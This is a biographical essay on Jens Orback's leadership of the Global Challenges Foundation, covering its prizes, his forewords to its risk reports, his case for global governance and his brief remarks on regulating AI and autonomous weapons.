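It is hard to say what the prize achieved. Governments would still have to adopt any good ideas the competition found, and they have not rewritten the UN Charter. The Global Challenges Foundation has remained interested in UN reform. Samarasinghe is now one of its senior advisors, and the partners listed on its *Initiatives* page include the Article 109 Coalition, which wants the UN to hold a conference to review its Charter.

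### When Orback ran it

Orback took charge of the GCF at least sixteen months after leaving the Palme Center in 2016, a gap that short biographies of him tend to omit. Carin Ism was the foundation's executive director when she addressed the Stockholm forum on 28 May 2018. According to her profile on the course website Coursalytics, *Carin Ism*, she built up the foundation and led it through the prize before moving to Bitnation, a project on new technology and governance. The judging panel is the only work Orback is known to have done for the foundation while Ism ran it.

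Orback was executive director of the Global Challenges Foundation by 15 May 2019, when its press release *Ten winners at The Educators’ Challenge Awards* (2019) quoted him in that role. He most likely took over in the second half of 2018, once the prize was over, but the two firm dates are almost a year apart.

Orback was an unusual choice for this foundation. Its board has long had close ties to Swedish finance, and four of the seven members in September 2026 had worked for the same business magazine, Affärsvärlden. Orback came from the labour movement, but he also had an economics degree, had worked at a bank for a year, and had spent eight years running an international organisation with a difficult budget. The board probably valued that experience more than it minded his party membership.

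Orback stepped down as executive director at some point between 14 December 2023 and 5 March 2025. He signed the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2024 risk report as executive director, and the foundation's *Press room* dates what is evidently the same report to 14 December 2023. By 5 March 2025 he was strategic advisor, according to the foundation's *Op-ed* (2025), a notice about a newspaper article he had co-written. The description of his photograph on that page still has the old title, apparently a leftover.

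It is unclear who ran the foundation immediately after Orback. In May 2025 Anja Olin Pape, who had led its work on international cooperation, became head of programmes. In the foundation's interview *Anja Olin Pape on Her New Role as Head of Programmes* (2025), she talked about steering its work with her colleagues. The foundation listed no executive director among its staff in June 2026. Olin Pape became executive director on 1 July 2026, and the foundation's announcement, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026), names no predecessor. The heads of department may have shared the work for a year or more, or someone may have held the job after Orback and left before June 2026.

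Olin Pape had been at the foundation for six years, so she arrived while Orback was in charge. In September 2026, Orback was still the foundation's strategic advisor and an adjunct board member. An adjunct member usually attends board meetings without being a full member, and the foundation lists him with its advisors rather than its board.

### Teachers, surveys and annual reports

In May 2019, Orback hosted the London awards for the Educators' Challenge, a much smaller competition than the New Shape Prize. It was for people who teach or communicate about global risks, including schoolteachers, journalists, game developers and influencers. The foundation received 72 entries from 30 countries, and ten winners got 5,000 dollars each. The winning entries included a game about democracy, a school curriculum in complexity science and a project that sent young people to sea as climate ambassadors.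 The public's favourite was a plan for a global security system as an alternative to war.

Ten awards of that size come to 50,000 dollars, less than 3 per cent of what the foundation had given the New Shape winners a year earlier. Orback, a former television presenter, said the aim was to find out how to get young people and the general public interested in global risks. It is not known whether any of the winning ideas reached many pupils.

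In 2020 the foundation surveyed 10,000 people in ten countries. Orback also gave interviews. In March 2022, for example, Jodi Butts, host of the podcast @Risk, asked him about the leading risks in the episode *Global Catastrophic Risks with Jens Orback*.

His most regular writing for the foundation was the foreword to its reports on global catastrophic risks. His foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (Benedict, Heymann and colleagues, 2022) dealt mostly with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He wrote that the war had pushed up food prices and threatened energy supplies, and that governments had then shelved green energy plans to deal with the immediate crisis. He sensibly concluded that governments should handle several risks at once and not reduce one by making another worse. He was disappointed by the COP27 climate talks but welcomed the new fund to compensate poorer countries for climate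 damage.

He also wrote that nuclear weapons were more likely to be used than at any time since the nuclear age began. That is a very strong claim, since the nuclear age includes the Cuban missile crisis, and he gave no estimate to support it. The report's chapter on nuclear weapons has almost the same sentence, so he was probably relying on its experts. In an article that April, several weeks into the war, he had written only that the risk of nuclear war had not changed since the close calls of the twentieth century.

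In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (Rockström, Obura and colleagues, 2024), he wanted the world to take practical steps now while also thinking about much bigger reforms. On nuclear weapons, for example, this meant supporting the everyday work of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and persuading more countries to sign the treaty that bans them. He wanted countries without nuclear weapons to have a voice in the talks, because they would suffer from a nuclear war too. The Palme Center had also worked for a worldwide ban when he led it.

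The forewords are only partly a guide to Orback's own thinking. Several lines from the 2024 foreword reappear almost word for word two years later, including a hopeful passage about the Earth's built-in resilience. Such reuse is normal in institutional writing, and staff may well have drafted some of the text.

In the 2026 foreword, Orback calls himself "a big fan of rules" and explains that they protected him as the smallest child in his class and the youngest of his siblings. He thinks small countries need the same protection because the strong get their way when there are no rules. He adds that having rules may even give the weak some say in what those rules are.

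### His case for better global governance

The fullest statement of the argument under his own name is a short article from April 2022. Orback (2022), in *Global challenges demand global multistakeholder solutions*, starts from the standard formula in risk analysis:

risk = damage × probability

An invented example shows why the formula matters to him. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in the next decade and would kill 20,000 people. Multiplying the two gives 2,000 expected deaths. A pandemic with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the same decade that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, gives 800,000. The pandemic risk is therefore 400 times as large, even though the pandemic will almost certainly not happen in that decade.

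Orback concludes that when the possible damage is large enough, a low or uncertain probability is no reason to ignore a risk. The invented numbers partly support this conclusion. If the pandemic were a hundred times less likely than the experts thought, it would still account for 8,000 expected deaths, four times as many as the flood.

The weakness is that anyone can make a remote danger look urgent by imagining enough damage. Nobody has good statistics for events that have never happened, so the product is unreliable for them. Orback mostly avoids the problem by choosing dangers that have some history. He writes that some past pandemics killed more than a tenth of the world's population and that nuclear war came close several times in the last century. He also raises the possibility of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It would harm all later generations as well as the people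 alive at the time, but he does not say how to count those later generations.

The largest risks, such as those from greenhouse gases, viruses and nuclear weapons, cross borders. Everyone could gain from a common policy, but some do not think they would gain much, and others do not want to pay. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everybody else, so each country has a reason to let the others go first.

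Most international institutions date from the years after the Second World War, and Orback argues that their founders did not design them for today's threats. The World Health Organization cannot punish countries that fail to report how well prepared they are for an outbreak. Talks at the World Trade Organization have stalled, and its members make smaller deals among themselves. UN bodies depend on money that governments earmark for particular purposes, which distorts what they do. He considers the European Union the world's most advanced project of political integration, but it covers one region and its member governments decide where it goes.

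Little of this was new. The foundation had given the same reason for the New Shape Prize in 2016, before Orback worked there, and that reason follows closely from Szombatfalvy's view of where the threats come from. Orback restated the case in plain language and linked it to current events.

The examples are good, but they point to a problem that better design may not solve. Orback himself says UN reform has stalled because the great powers are pursuing their short-term national interests, and those same powers would have to agree to any replacement. A stronger World Health Organization is easy to design, but the governments that refused to give the present one power over them would probably refuse again. He had seen something similar in Iraqi Kurdistan, where he blamed the deadlock on a ruling party with little reason to settle.

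Perhaps for this reason, he considers an approach that can bypass governments. In a multistakeholder model, companies, charities, universities and public bodies involved in a problem work on it together, sometimes with no governments present. Orback reports that some researchers think this brings in more commitment and resources than traditional diplomacy. Participants also represent a function rather than a nation, which may make them more pragmatic. A shipping company and a port authority, for instance, might agree on cleaner fuel without national pride getting in the way.

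He is not convinced, though. He asks who such participants answer to, whether special interests would dominate, and whether the arrangement might increase inequality. He leaves these questions unanswered and says they need more study. The headline, which may be an editor's, is worded much more confidently than the article. His doubts are reasonable for a Social Democrat, since voters can't remove a company the way they can remove a government.

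A year later he was arguing for governments again. Rockström, Löfven and Orback (2023) presented a UN advisory board's proposals to Swedish readers in *Global disasters demand global solutions*. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist, sat on the GCF's board. Stefan Löfven, a former Social Democratic prime minister, was co-chair of the UN board and was therefore recommending his own report. The proposals included a faster end to fossil fuels, a date for abolishing nuclear weapons, a broader mandate for the Security Council, and more representative leadership at the IMF and the World Bank, where Orback had once helped coordinate Sweden's positions. The three wanted people to discuss the report before the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 and called it unacceptable for Sweden to pursue narrow national interests.

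By March 2025 he had turned to Europe's security. He and Folke Tersman, a philosopher at Uppsala University who had been on the New Shape jury, argued in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the EU had to strengthen its defence cooperation to defend a world based on rules. They said it also had to uphold its democratic values and do more for international law and the courts that apply it.

This fits slightly awkwardly with the 2026 foreword, where he warns against trying to out-arm one's neighbour. The two positions can be reconciled if Europe arms only to deter attack and accepts legal limits on how it fights. But the neighbour may not believe that Europe's aims are defensive, and arms races often start when both sides believe they are defending themselves.

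### What he has said about AI

Orback has published very little on AI, and the foundation's reports had covered it before he did. The 2022 report has a chapter on AI and classes it as an emerging risk, but Orback's foreword does not mention it. The report's introduction argues for acting early, on the grounds that climate change and nuclear weapons were also unknown a century ago and that a late response to climate change had made it much worse.

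The 2024 report has no AI chapter. This is surprising because it came out about a year after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, but the foundation had cut the list to climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. In an unsigned introduction, the foundation wrote that the impact of new technologies depends on the people who control them, and that this is another argument for better global governance. Many AI safety researchers would object that this assumes people will stay in control, because their main fear is of systems that nobody controls.

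His first known statement on AI is in the 2023 article with Rockström and Löfven. The three cited the UN board's proposal for a global commission to support the fair development of digital technology, whose work would include worldwide standards and regulations for developing and using AI. They clearly approved of the idea, but they gave it two sentences and did not say what the standards should require or who would enforce them.

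Orback gives more of his own views in the 2026 foreword, which was out by December 2025. He describes an arms race in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. He wants a legally binding agreement on how countries develop and use them, and calls the task "as urgent as it is complex and difficult". No such treaty existed when he wrote. He does not say which weapons a treaty should ban, or how inspectors could check what software a drone is running, which is much harder than counting missiles.

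Military AI suits his general argument well, because governments buy the weapons, each fears falling behind the others, and a treaty is the traditional answer. Civilian AI is a harder case for him, because private companies build the leading systems and any serious attempt to set standards would have to involve them. His 2022 questions about special interests and accountability would apply directly, but he has not applied them to AI.

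Orback has also not published anything on whether advanced AI might escape human control. The foundation now names AI without qualification among the global risks it works on, but it seems to give the subject less attention than the older ones. It made five podcast episodes with the programme Global Dispatches to accompany the 2026 report. The foundation's *Podcast series* page lists a general introduction and episodes on asteroids, weapons of mass destruction, ecological collapse and climate change. Of the five risks in the report, only military AI did not get its own episode.
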